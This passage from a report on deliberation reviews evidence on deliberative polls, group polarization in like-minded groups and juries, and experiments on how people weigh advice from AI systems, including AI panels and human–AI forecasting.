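| Keep protecting immigrants who were brought illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
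| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. After allowing for changes in the control group, Fishkin and colleagues count 20 as significant, including one where the parties ended up on the same side without moving significantly closer.

The parties rarely moved to a middle position. Republican support for accepting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democrats, who already opposed the idea, came to oppose it more strongly. Partisan polarization still fell, because Republicans moved much closer to the Democratic position. Both parties turned against the newborn bond, which Democrats had supported more at the start. On a Green New Deal, the gap between the parties widened slightly, from 4.59 to 4.98, because Republican support fell more than Democratic support.

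Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals, and the result remained significant on all 26 when compared with the control group. Without that comparison, the movement would prove little, since someone at 10 can only stay there or come down. However, Fishkin and colleagues had picked the proposals with the most room for agreement. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21.

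Participants also felt more warmly toward the other party. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

Most of the changes in participants' policy views did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and the remaining effect disappeared in comparisons with the control group.

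Voting showed a different pattern. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. But they estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, or six among people who began slightly left of centre, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Survey dropout cannot account for the rest, because the differences between the two groups' characteristics stayed stable. Some of the gap could still reflect differences that existed between the groups before the weekend in Dallas.

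### Knowledge gains and automated moderators

Participants were no better at saying which party controlled the House and the Senate at the end of the weekend in Dallas than at the start, but they were significantly better ten months later. The organisers had not taught them this, so Fishkin and colleagues think the event had prompted people to inform themselves. This is narrow evidence about general political knowledge, since it comes from two simple questions unrelated to the merits of the 47 proposals.

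A 2021 poll on climate and energy comes closer to measuring what people learned about the topic. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, compares 962 participants in 104 online groups with a control group of 661. Participants' agreement with four statements about climate change increased, most of all among those who had been least favourable to climate action. For someone who began at 8 on a policy scale where 10 is least favourable, agreement rose by an estimated 1.2 or so points out of 10 more than for a similar person in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues call the statements factual, but they also describe the score as a measure of belief that climate change is a problem, so it probably reflects some opinion as well as knowledge.

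Software moderated these groups. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform queues speakers for turns of up to 45 seconds, prompts quiet members to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It leaves some decisions to the group. For example, before moving on from a proposal, it asks members to vote on whether they have covered the arguments for and against it.

The results resembled those from Dallas. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, while Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, a link that hardly existed in the control group. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other polls had rated human moderators. Randomly assigning groups to the software or a human moderator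 would make this comparison more reliable.

Stanford has continued to use the platform, including for a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. At a later event on AI wearables, the software again managed the small groups while human experts answered their questions in plenary sessions (Stanford, 2026). People still moderate some events. For example, a student was a moderator at Stanford's *NextGen Roundtable* before the 2026 midterm elections.

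Some recent samples are much smaller than the one in Dallas. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67. An estimate that half of Coloradans support a proposal, based on 52 people, has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if the sample is random.

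### Criticisms and replies

Random invitations do not guarantee a random sample, because people can decline. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that men, young people, the less educated and those with little interest in the topic are underrepresented among those who attend. Organisers try to compensate with repeated calls, payments and free travel. Before America in One Room, participants and the control group gave similar answers to five of seven general knowledge questions and held virtually the same opinions of people who strongly disagreed with them, so participants don't seem to have been unusually open-minded from the start. Recruitment rules can also leave people out. Only registered voters were eligible for America in One Room, so no undocumented immigrant took part when the groups discussed whether undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country.

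A slanted briefing could also produce the opinion changes. Fishkin and colleagues reply that experts with opposing views checked the materials, and that over 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. Participants also moved right on the economy and left in the other four policy areas, which is hard to explain by a uniform political slant. Still, people are unlikely to notice a missing argument if they have never heard it.

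The choice of proposals also matters, because balanced arguments for and against each proposal cannot make up for an option left off the list. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere as partners in the November 2025 forum, and such companies have a commercial interest in the answers. Much of the evidence on deliberative polls also comes from people who run them, including Fishkin, although the data from America in One Room are public, so others can check the analysis.

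Fading effects are a bigger problem for some purposes than for others. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a poll meant to advise a government only has to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Fading also matters less for a minister who decides the day after deliberating than for a voter who may face months of campaigning before the election. Some changes fade only partly. At a later America in One Room event on democratic reform, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent and was still at 38 per cent three months later.

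Transcripts give critics more reason to worry about domination than attitude scores do. Rationing turns evidently did not equalise participation in Shaping Our Future, an online poll of about 600 young Americans held in May 2021 on the same automated platform. Among those who spoke, men talked 34 per cent longer than comparable women on the first day and 54 per cent longer on the second. White participants and those with at least a bachelor's degree also talked more than others. On the first day, 61 of 589 participants never spoke, and less educated participants were much more likely to stay silent.

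Yet groups did not reliably move towards the views of the people who talked most. They moved towards their advantaged members' initial views in 48 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on how advantage was defined, when chance alone would give about half. The most vocal members' views clearly influenced others when groups discussed ranked-choice voting, but not on most other topics. Most of these participants were students, and the organisers had not chosen them at random, so an older and more varied group might have behaved differently.

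None of these replies shows that participants ended up with better views. Nobody knows the correct number of refugees to accept, and a persuasive falsehood could also have narrowed the gap between the parties. Fishkin and colleagues therefore look for signs that participants had reasons for changing their views. In the climate poll, each one-point increase in a participant's belief score went with a shift of about 0.35 points towards climate action, compared with 0.21 in the control group. This correlation does not show whether beliefs or policy views changed first, or whether the beliefs were accurate. Organisers could learn more by also asking participants to forecast figures such as next year's national emissions, and scoring the forecasts when the figures come out.

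### What an AI adviser could reproduce

Much of the procedure does not depend on other people. A chatbot can give the arguments for and against each option, answer follow-up questions as an expert panel would, and check doubtful claims. It could also ask for the user's view before and after, so that the user notices how much it has changed. A private chat also protects the user from group pressure, because no colleague is watching.

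In a deliberative poll, people on opposing sides agree on the briefing, and every participant reads both cases. But a minister who asks a chatbot for the case for rationing may receive only that case, and no committee has checked the answer for balance. Developers or governments could fix this by building a vetted briefing into the system and having it present the opposing case unprompted.

Other participants are harder to replace with an AI advisor. Fishkin and colleagues report that people's opinions changed little or not at all when researchers gave them the information from a deliberative poll without the discussion. They also cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others, or expect those judgments to have consequences. A minister using a chatbot may still expect their judgments to have consequences,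 but can avoid justifying them by closing the window when an objection becomes awkward.

Participants also know things that nobody has written down. Many participants in Dallas had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and they talked about those experiences when discussing immigration. A chatbot could describe a similar family, but participants in Dallas could question someone who knew such a family, and had to do it face to face.

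## What happens when like-minded groups talk

Unlike deliberative polls, which bring together people who disagree, parties, campaign teams and most cabinets choose their members partly for their views, so their discussions begin with a shared leaning. In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such groups are predictably prone to group polarization, especially when they meet regularly and rarely hear competing views. Later experiments support this prediction for some like-minded groups, but not all.

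### The Colorado experiment

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They screened out people whose politics did not fit their city's reputation and formed ten groups, usually of six people, all from the same city. Participants first recorded their views, individually and anonymously, on whether the United States should sign an international treaty to combat global warming, whether employers should give preference to members of disadvantaged groups (affirmative action), and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then discussed the questions and tried to agree on an answer to each, after which everyone recorded their own views again.

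Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) that on all three issues, the people from Boulder became more liberal on average and the people from Colorado Springs more conservative. Many of the conservatives were neutral about the climate treaty before they talked and strongly opposed to it afterwards, while the liberals, who already favoured it, came to favour it more. Views within the groups also became significantly less diverse. Some Boulder groups had been fairly close to some Colorado Springs groups on the treaty and on affirmative action before the discussions, but the two cities were further apart afterwards.

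Participants gave their final answers anonymously, so they had little reason to exaggerate them to please the group. But the experiment had no mixed groups and no control group, so it cannot show how much of the shift came from like-mindedness and how much from simply talking about politics. It also does not show that the new views were worse.

### Why agreement makes people more extreme

One explanation is an unbalanced pool of arguments. Suppose five ministers who lean towards gas rationing each know two arguments for it that the others don't know, and all know the same single argument against it. Once they have shared these, every minister has heard ten arguments for rationing and still only one against, though nobody has lied or put pressure on anyone. The ministers go wrong only if they treat those eleven arguments as a fair sample of all the arguments, since five opponents of rationing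 might have supplied ten others.

Another explanation is social comparison. People want their group to think well of them, and they judge where they stand by comparing themselves with the other members. A minister who is proud of being tough on the neighbouring state may discover that everyone else in the room is just as tough, and then take a harder line to stand out.

Agreement can also make people more extreme by making them more confident. People who are unsure often stay near the middle of a scale. When they learn that others share their view, they feel less need to hedge, so they move further toward one end, even if they have heard no new arguments.

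To separate these causes, psychologists have told some participants only which positions other people took, and given others only the arguments, without saying how many people accepted them. In a 1986 review of the research, Daniel Isenberg concluded that arguments and social comparison both contribute to group polarization, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Robert Baron and colleagues tested the confidence explanation in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996) and found that people's views could become more extreme simply because they learned that others agreed.

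More recent evidence suggests that how well people justify an argument matters more than whether it is new. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used language models to rate 6,232 statements from Shaping Our Future, the online poll of young Americans. Each extra point of average support in a group's discussion, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive), went with a shift of 1.6 points out of 10 towards the proposal. The shift was about 2.1 points in groups whose statements scored one point above average for justification on a five-point scale. Novelty made no detectable difference. Members who never spoke on a topic also shifted, by about 1.2 points, so people don't have to defend a position aloud to move towards it.

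The groups were randomly mixed, and the study was observational. Some participants may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them. For "justification", the model rated only whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. These can be vivid but unrepresentative, and a chatbot can produce any number of them for either side.

Sunstein adds that groups with a strong shared identity, such as Republicans or lawyers, shift more than groups of strangers. This may be one reason laboratory studies of strangers underestimate how much groups within a political party shift.

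### Judges and juries

Even judges, who are trained to decide on the merits, vote differently depending on which colleagues they sit with. US federal courts of appeals randomly assign cases to panels of three judges, so the same judge sits with different colleagues. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough proxy for ideology. They predicted that in politically contested areas of law, judges would vote along party lines, and would do so more when both colleagues were from their own party and less when both were from the other party.

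Sunstein and colleagues found that all three predictions held in areas such as affirmative action, sex discrimination, sexual harassment and disability. Democratic appointees' votes varied more with their colleagues than Republican appointees' votes did. In several other areas, including criminal appeals, the appointing president's party did not predict votes. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the subject. World Commerce Review's *The influence of politics on circuit court decisions* quotes the 2004 study's warning that its findings apply to "domains where ideology would be expected to play a larger role".

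Random assignment makes this good evidence that colleagues affect votes, but a judge's vote may not reflect what the judge believes. An outnumbered judge may join the majority because the other two were persuasive, or because writing a dissent takes time and wouldn't change the outcome. Psychologists often call a change in what a group decides a "choice shift" and reserve "group polarization" for a change in what its members privately think.

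Juries can produce a choice shift even when their members were not selected for their opinions. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens in total. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had chosen before talking. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in arguments about money, which favors the side that wants a higher figure.

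Averaging could explain part of such a gap. Sunstein imagines a jury deciding on punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The awards the jurors first want have a median of $1 million but an average of $1.5 million, because a few jurors want very large awards. If the jury simply settled on the average, its award would be 50 per cent above the median without anybody having changed their mind. But Sunstein also considers it quite possible for a jury to award as much as its most severe member first wanted, or even more, which averaging cannot explain.

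### Like-minded groups with rules

Researchers in Turku, Finland, tested in 2012 whether careful procedures could prevent polarization. They surveyed local people about immigration, left out those with middling views, and randomly assigned volunteers from the camps on either side to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group. All 207 discussion participants saw a balanced factual briefing. Trained moderators then read out rules about respecting others, justifying opinions and staying open to other views, and the groups talked for most of a day. The researchers scored attitudes from 0 to 14, where 14 is the most favourable to immigration.

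People who opposed immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only with each other. Their average rose by 0.67 points in like-minded groups and by 1.79 in mixed groups. Supporters did not change significantly in mixed groups. In like-minded groups they became slightly more favourable, which is a small amount of group polarization.

The first of these results is less impressive when compared with the control group. Opponents in the control group rose by 0.49 points without attending any discussion, so talking in like-minded groups added only about 0.18. The rise in the control group may be regression to the middle, an effect of random error that may also explain some of the moderation in deliberative polls. Supporters in the control group fell by 0.51 while those in like-minded groups rose, so supporters in like-minded groups polarized by more than half a point relative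 to the control group. The experiment shows that like-minded groups do not always become more extreme, but it is weak evidence that talking among themselves made them more moderate.

People evidently learned from the briefing, since correct answers to the immigration questions rose from 43 to 63 per cent, with similar gains in every type of group. Among the supporters in like-minded groups, only those who had learned nothing became more extreme. Such people are hard to identify in advance. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found no difference in socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profiles between participants in a Finnish immigration experiment who became more extreme and those who became more moderate.

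Every group in Turku had the same briefing and rules, so the experiment could not show which of them mattered. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) came closer to separating their effects. It reports a 2014 experiment on the status of Swedish, Finland's second national language, which Finnish-speaking pupils have to study. All 187 participants received neutral factual material and talked for two hours with people on their own side. Half of them, chosen at random, had discussion rules and an active moderator. The other half talked freely while the moderator only listened. The table gives average support for Swedish, on a scale from 0 to 14, before and after the discussion.

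| | Critics of Swedish | Supporters of Swedish | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and active moderator | 4.15 → 4.47 | 10.24 → 10.21 | 6.09 → 5.74 |
| Free discussion | 4.15 → 3.90 | 10.18 → 10.55 | 6.03 → 6.65 |

Free discussion moved the camps further apart, as in Colorado, and discussion with rules brought them slightly closer. The effects were small, with members of the free-discussion groups moving outwards by an average of 0.31 points, about 2 per cent of the scale. Luskin and colleagues found an equally large average movement in the opposite direction in 21 deliberative polls. The experiment's significance tests treated people who had talked together as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Still, random assignment makes this the most direct evidence that the way a like-minded group talks affects whether it polarizes.

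### Groups that had to divide money

*Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) found like-minded groups that became less extreme without a briefing or a moderator. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, 216 people, mostly students, decided how many of ten points (worth 50 cents each) to keep and how many to give to a local refugee organisation. They decided alone, then in groups of three after an anonymous online chat, and then alone again. Some groups contained only people who had kept more than six points, others only people who had kept fewer than six, and the rest were mixed.

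| Average points kept | Alone | Group vote | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish groups | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Generous groups | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed groups | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

All three types of group voted for something closer to an equal split than their members had chosen alone, although the change in the generous groups was not statistically significant. In the selfish groups, most of the shift disappeared when members chose alone again, so regression to the mean explains little of it. The arguments don't seem to have persuaded those members either. Jachimowicz and Puppe think that members followed a norm of fairness while others were watching. In the chats, people appealed to fairness more often than they argued for keeping more or keeping less.

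This limits what we can conclude about politics from the experiment. Nearly everyone recognises an equal split as fair, so the shared norm lay in the middle of the scale. Conservatives discussing civil unions in Colorado Springs had no such midpoint to agree on, and the position that would earn a member the most respect was probably towards one end of the scale. The selfish groups also started so close to the maximum that they had little room to become more extreme.

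### What reconciles the results

The like-minded groups in these experiments differed in several ways:

| Experiment | Neutral briefing | Rules and active moderator | Joint decision | Private views afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No | No | Yes | More extreme |
| Swedish, free discussion | Yes | No | No | More extreme |
| Swedish, with rules | Yes | Yes | No | Not more extreme |
| Immigration | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly more extreme among supporters only |
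| Dividing money | No | No | Yes | Almost unchanged |

A neutral briefing did not prevent polarization in the free discussions of the Swedish language. Discussions with rules and an active moderator did not polarize, but the experiment tested the two together, so either one might have worked alone. Lindell and colleagues describe the moderator's task in a like-minded group as getting members to examine their own arguments and reminding them that people outside the room disagree, perhaps with good reason.

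In Turku, mixing the groups helped only among opponents of immigration, who moved more than twice as far when supporters were present. The supporters hardly moved. Deliberative polls combine mixed groups with a briefing and a moderator, so it is not surprising that their participants rarely become more extreme the way the Colorado groups did.

The need for a joint verdict doesn't fully explain why groups polarize. Luskin and colleagues credit its absence for part of the polls' success, but the free discussions in the Swedish study polarized without one, and the groups dividing money became more moderate with one. None of these experiments randomly varied whether a group had to decide together. Jachimowicz and Puppe varied only the voting rule, and found that selfish groups kept 6.8 points when they had to be unanimous and 7.6 when the median vote decided. A joint decision may strengthen whatever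 norm the members already share, whether moderate or extreme.

It would also be unwise to stop like-minded people from talking among themselves. Sunstein points out that mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members, who may need a discussion of their own first to work out what they think. Such separate discussions become dangerous when the participants never go on to talk with people outside their group.

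### Checking an AI adviser for the same conditions

A chatbot that echoes its user could create a like-minded group of two. Researchers can test for the conditions that made human groups more extreme:

1. Ask the adviser the same question as users with opposite leanings, and count the reasons it gives on each side. If each user gets mostly reasons for their own view, the pool of arguments is unbalanced.
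2. Tell some users only that the adviser agrees with them, and give others only its reasons. If bare agreement makes people more confident or more extreme, the adviser is working through corroboration.
3. Add the user's party or home town to the question and see whether the recommendation changes. This tests whether the adviser appeals to a shared identity.
4. Record whether the adviser asks users to justify their view and raises the best opposing argument without being asked, as an active moderator might.
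5. Repeat the conversations over several weeks with no other source of advice, since Sunstein expects the largest shifts in groups that keep meeting without hearing competing views.

In each test, users should record their views privately before the conversation, right after it and some weeks later. A control group should answer the same questions without the adviser.

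## How people weigh advice, and whether it makes them more accurate

An adviser's accuracy and balance matter only as far as people follow the advice. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how far people move towards advice, mostly with human advisers, and have usually found that they move less than they should. With AI advisers, people also follow advice too much, and the same person can make both mistakes in one sitting.

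### The advice-taking experiment

In the standard experiment a participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a minister thinks the stored gas will last 40 days, a chatbot estimates 60, and the minister settles on 46. The weight on the advice is (46 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the minister ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

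*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their judgments 37 per cent of the way towards the advice when experimenters described the adviser neutrally, 48 per cent when the adviser sounded expert and 32 per cent when the adviser sounded poor. This description was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight participants gave the advice; their age, gender and national culture made no difference.

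Whether 37 per cent is too little depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the minister's own estimates are typically off by ten days. The table shows how far off the final estimate typically is with each of two advisers, assuming that neither adviser's errors are related to the minister's and that nobody's estimates are systematically too high or too low.

| Weight of advice | Adviser who misses by 10 days | Adviser who misses by 5 days |
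|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

If an adviser is only as accurate as the minister, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, and using 0.3 instead adds half a day to the error. If the adviser is twice as accurate, the best weight is 0.8. A minister who gives that adviser's advice a weight of 0.3 still improves on their own estimate, but would have done much better by copying the advice.

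People lose more accuracy by underweighting advice when they have several advisers. Yaniv (2012) notes that they give the other opinions about the same total weight, almost regardless of how many there are. If the minister had four independent advisers, each as accurate as the minister, their opinions should together get 80 per cent of the weight.

Bailey and colleagues review several explanations for why people discount advice. People know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. They worry about bad advice more than they look forward to good advice. They may also want to feel that the decision is their own. The first explanation applies less to chatbots, because they explain their advice at length when asked.

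People discount advice partly because they have already made their own estimate. A minister who asks a chatbot before forming a view has no earlier view to defend and will probably follow the advice more closely. That helps the minister if the chatbot's estimate is more accurate, but it leaves the cabinet with one fewer independent estimate.

The average weight also hides differences between people. An average of 0.3 can mean that everyone moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it fully and the other seven ignored it. In practice, people often either keep their own estimate or adopt the advice in full.

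### Distrust and overtrust

People's attitudes to advice from algorithms depend heavily on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think this aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. A minister who believes that this gas crisis is unlike any other might therefore reject a forecast that an energy trader would accept.

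People can say they prefer an adviser's advice without being influenced more by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with a human or an LLM how much to donate. The LLM shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often, and participants preferred its advice. But they donated about as much after talking to the LLM as after talking to a human or to nobody. By contrast, in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the chatbot's advice swayed people's judgments even when it gave no reasons.

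Distrust and overtrust are easiest to measure on questions with a right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each of them 50 cases of one type. Participants predicted one of three things: whether a person in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. They made a first prediction, saw AI advice with a short explanation, then made a final prediction. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o put its reasons into ordinary language. The table shows what participants with a single adviser did when they disagreed with it.

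| Task | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffending | 36% | 73% |
| Dating | 42% | 56% |

In the income task, participants gave up about half of their correct answers and kept about two fifths of their wrong ones. In the reoffending task, they kept a larger share of their correct answers but rejected most of the good advice. Telling people to trust AI more, or less, would mostly reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. To reduce both, people need some way to recognize which advice is wrong.

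Some people also credit an AI with abilities that nobody has demonstrated to them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox. In the basic version, participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet 41 per cent took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had determined its contents. In a larger repeat, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent with an AI and 15 per cent without.

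The AI in these experiments did not actually predict anything, and participants had no information about its accuracy. Those in the larger repeat still guessed that it was right about 62 per cent of the time. Leaving the dollar is not necessarily irrational, since someone who believes in the prediction may treat their own choice as evidence of what Box B contains. The experiments do not show that people considered fewer options, although the paper's title suggests they did. There were only two options, and Naito and Shirado recorded which one people chose, not how many they considered. The effect is also not specific to AI. In written scenarios such as a job interview, 27 per cent of people gave up the sure gain when an AI had made the prediction, and 37 per cent when a human expert had.

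### Panels of AI advisers

A minister who distrusts one chatbot can ask several. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether this improves accuracy by giving some participants three or five advisers instead of one, each right 70 per cent of the time. With three advisers rather than one, average accuracy in the income task rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent, and median accuracy in the dating task rose from 64 to 68 per cent. There was no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers produced no significant gain over one in any task.

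How the advisers split mattered more than how many there were. With three advisers, whether unanimous or divided two to one, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in every comparison except unanimous advice on income, where participants were already doing well. With five, a four-to-one split improved accuracy in all three tasks, but a three-to-two split improved it in none. The next table shows how often participants in the five-adviser groups switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

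| Task | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people, and the arithmetic gives this some support. If the advisers' errors were independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a three-to-two majority would be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a two-to-one majority, but participants gained from two-to-one majorities and not from three-to-two ones. However, the advisers had all learned from the same 500 examples, so their errors were probably correlated, and three-to-two splits may simply have occurred on the cases that were hardest for everyone.

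Unanimous panels could also mislead people. When three advisers all agreed on a wrong answer about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time. When one adviser dissented, they kept it 60 per cent of the time. The difference was similar in the other two tasks (42 against 75 per cent for reoffending, and 32 against 65 per cent for dating). A single dissenting adviser therefore made people much less likely to give in to a mistaken majority, but also less willing to accept a correct one.

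Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people take agreement as a sign that the majority is right, from normative conformity, in which they go along to fit in or avoid friction. The panels seem to have influenced people mainly through informational conformity. One participant wrote that repeated opposing views made the majority "seem more correct". Some described feeling pushed, but average ratings of pressure were only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups. Giving a three-member panel human names, photographs and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed it.

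Following a unanimous panel was also mostly sensible in this experiment, because such panels were usually right. Agreement among commercial chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many of their errors.

### Better than what?

Claims that AI improves decisions can refer to three different results:

- **The person does better with the AI than alone.** This is a reason for the minister to consult it.
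- **The person with the AI does better than the AI alone.** This is a reason for the minister to keep the final say on grounds of accuracy, as opposed to democratic accountability.
- **The person does better after the AI is gone.** This suggests that the minister has learned something.

In the dating task, the typical participant was right 68 per cent of the time with three advisers. This was better than with one adviser, but still worse than the advisers alone, who were each right 70 per cent of the time.

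Meta-analyses find the same pattern. The best known, from 2024, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. By October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives both sets of averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
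|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI outperforms about 70 per cent of people without it. The shortfall of 0.35 rests on much less evidence, since only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also sets the benchmark slightly too high, because some of its lead will be luck. The averages combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, and results varied widely between studies, so they cannot predict how much a particular minister would gain.

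In the 2024 data, the second comparison depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. The earlier table of gas estimates shows why this could happen even if people treat advice as they always have. If the adviser is twice as accurate as the minister, the minister must give the advice a weight of more than 0.6 to do better than the adviser alone, and people rarely give advice that much weight. As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by giving its advice the weight they would give a colleague's.

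*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found that explanations, which are meant to help users recognise the AI's mistakes, were not enough on their own. When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the human or the AI alone. When they also learned the right answers, it scored 0.30 above, although the margin of error includes zero. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

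Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over what people achieved alone. This does not contradict Berger and colleagues, because explanations can produce such gains without helping people spot the AI's errors. They can persuade people to accept more advice, which helps whenever the AI is the better judge.

Ministers seldom get the kind of feedback these participants had. A gas crisis happens once, its outcome may not be known for months, and nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. A minister could get some feedback by recording their own forecasts and the chatbot's on many smaller questions, such as next week's gas price, and scoring both.

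### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting experiments resemble a minister's work more closely than income or dating predictions do, and nobody can look up the answers. In an early experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six events. People with a leading model of the time were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no forecasts. One version of the assistant was instructed to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy, and another was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. Even the second version improved accuracy. With one unusual question excluded, the gains were 41 per cent with the first version and 29 per cent with the second.

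That result could mean that discussing a question in detail helps even when the advice is poor, or that a badly instructed model still gave its users useful information they lacked. The experiment had no group without any AI and did not compare users with the assistant working alone. It found no consistent sign that the assistants made the crowd's combined forecast worse by making individual forecasts too similar.

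*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a newer pilot study, does include both comparisons. Each team of three discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events, and each member then entered their own forecast. The questions covered economics, international relations and business, and were resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had no AI, and the others used either GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two much smaller open models. Ming sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

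| Forecasters | Number | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
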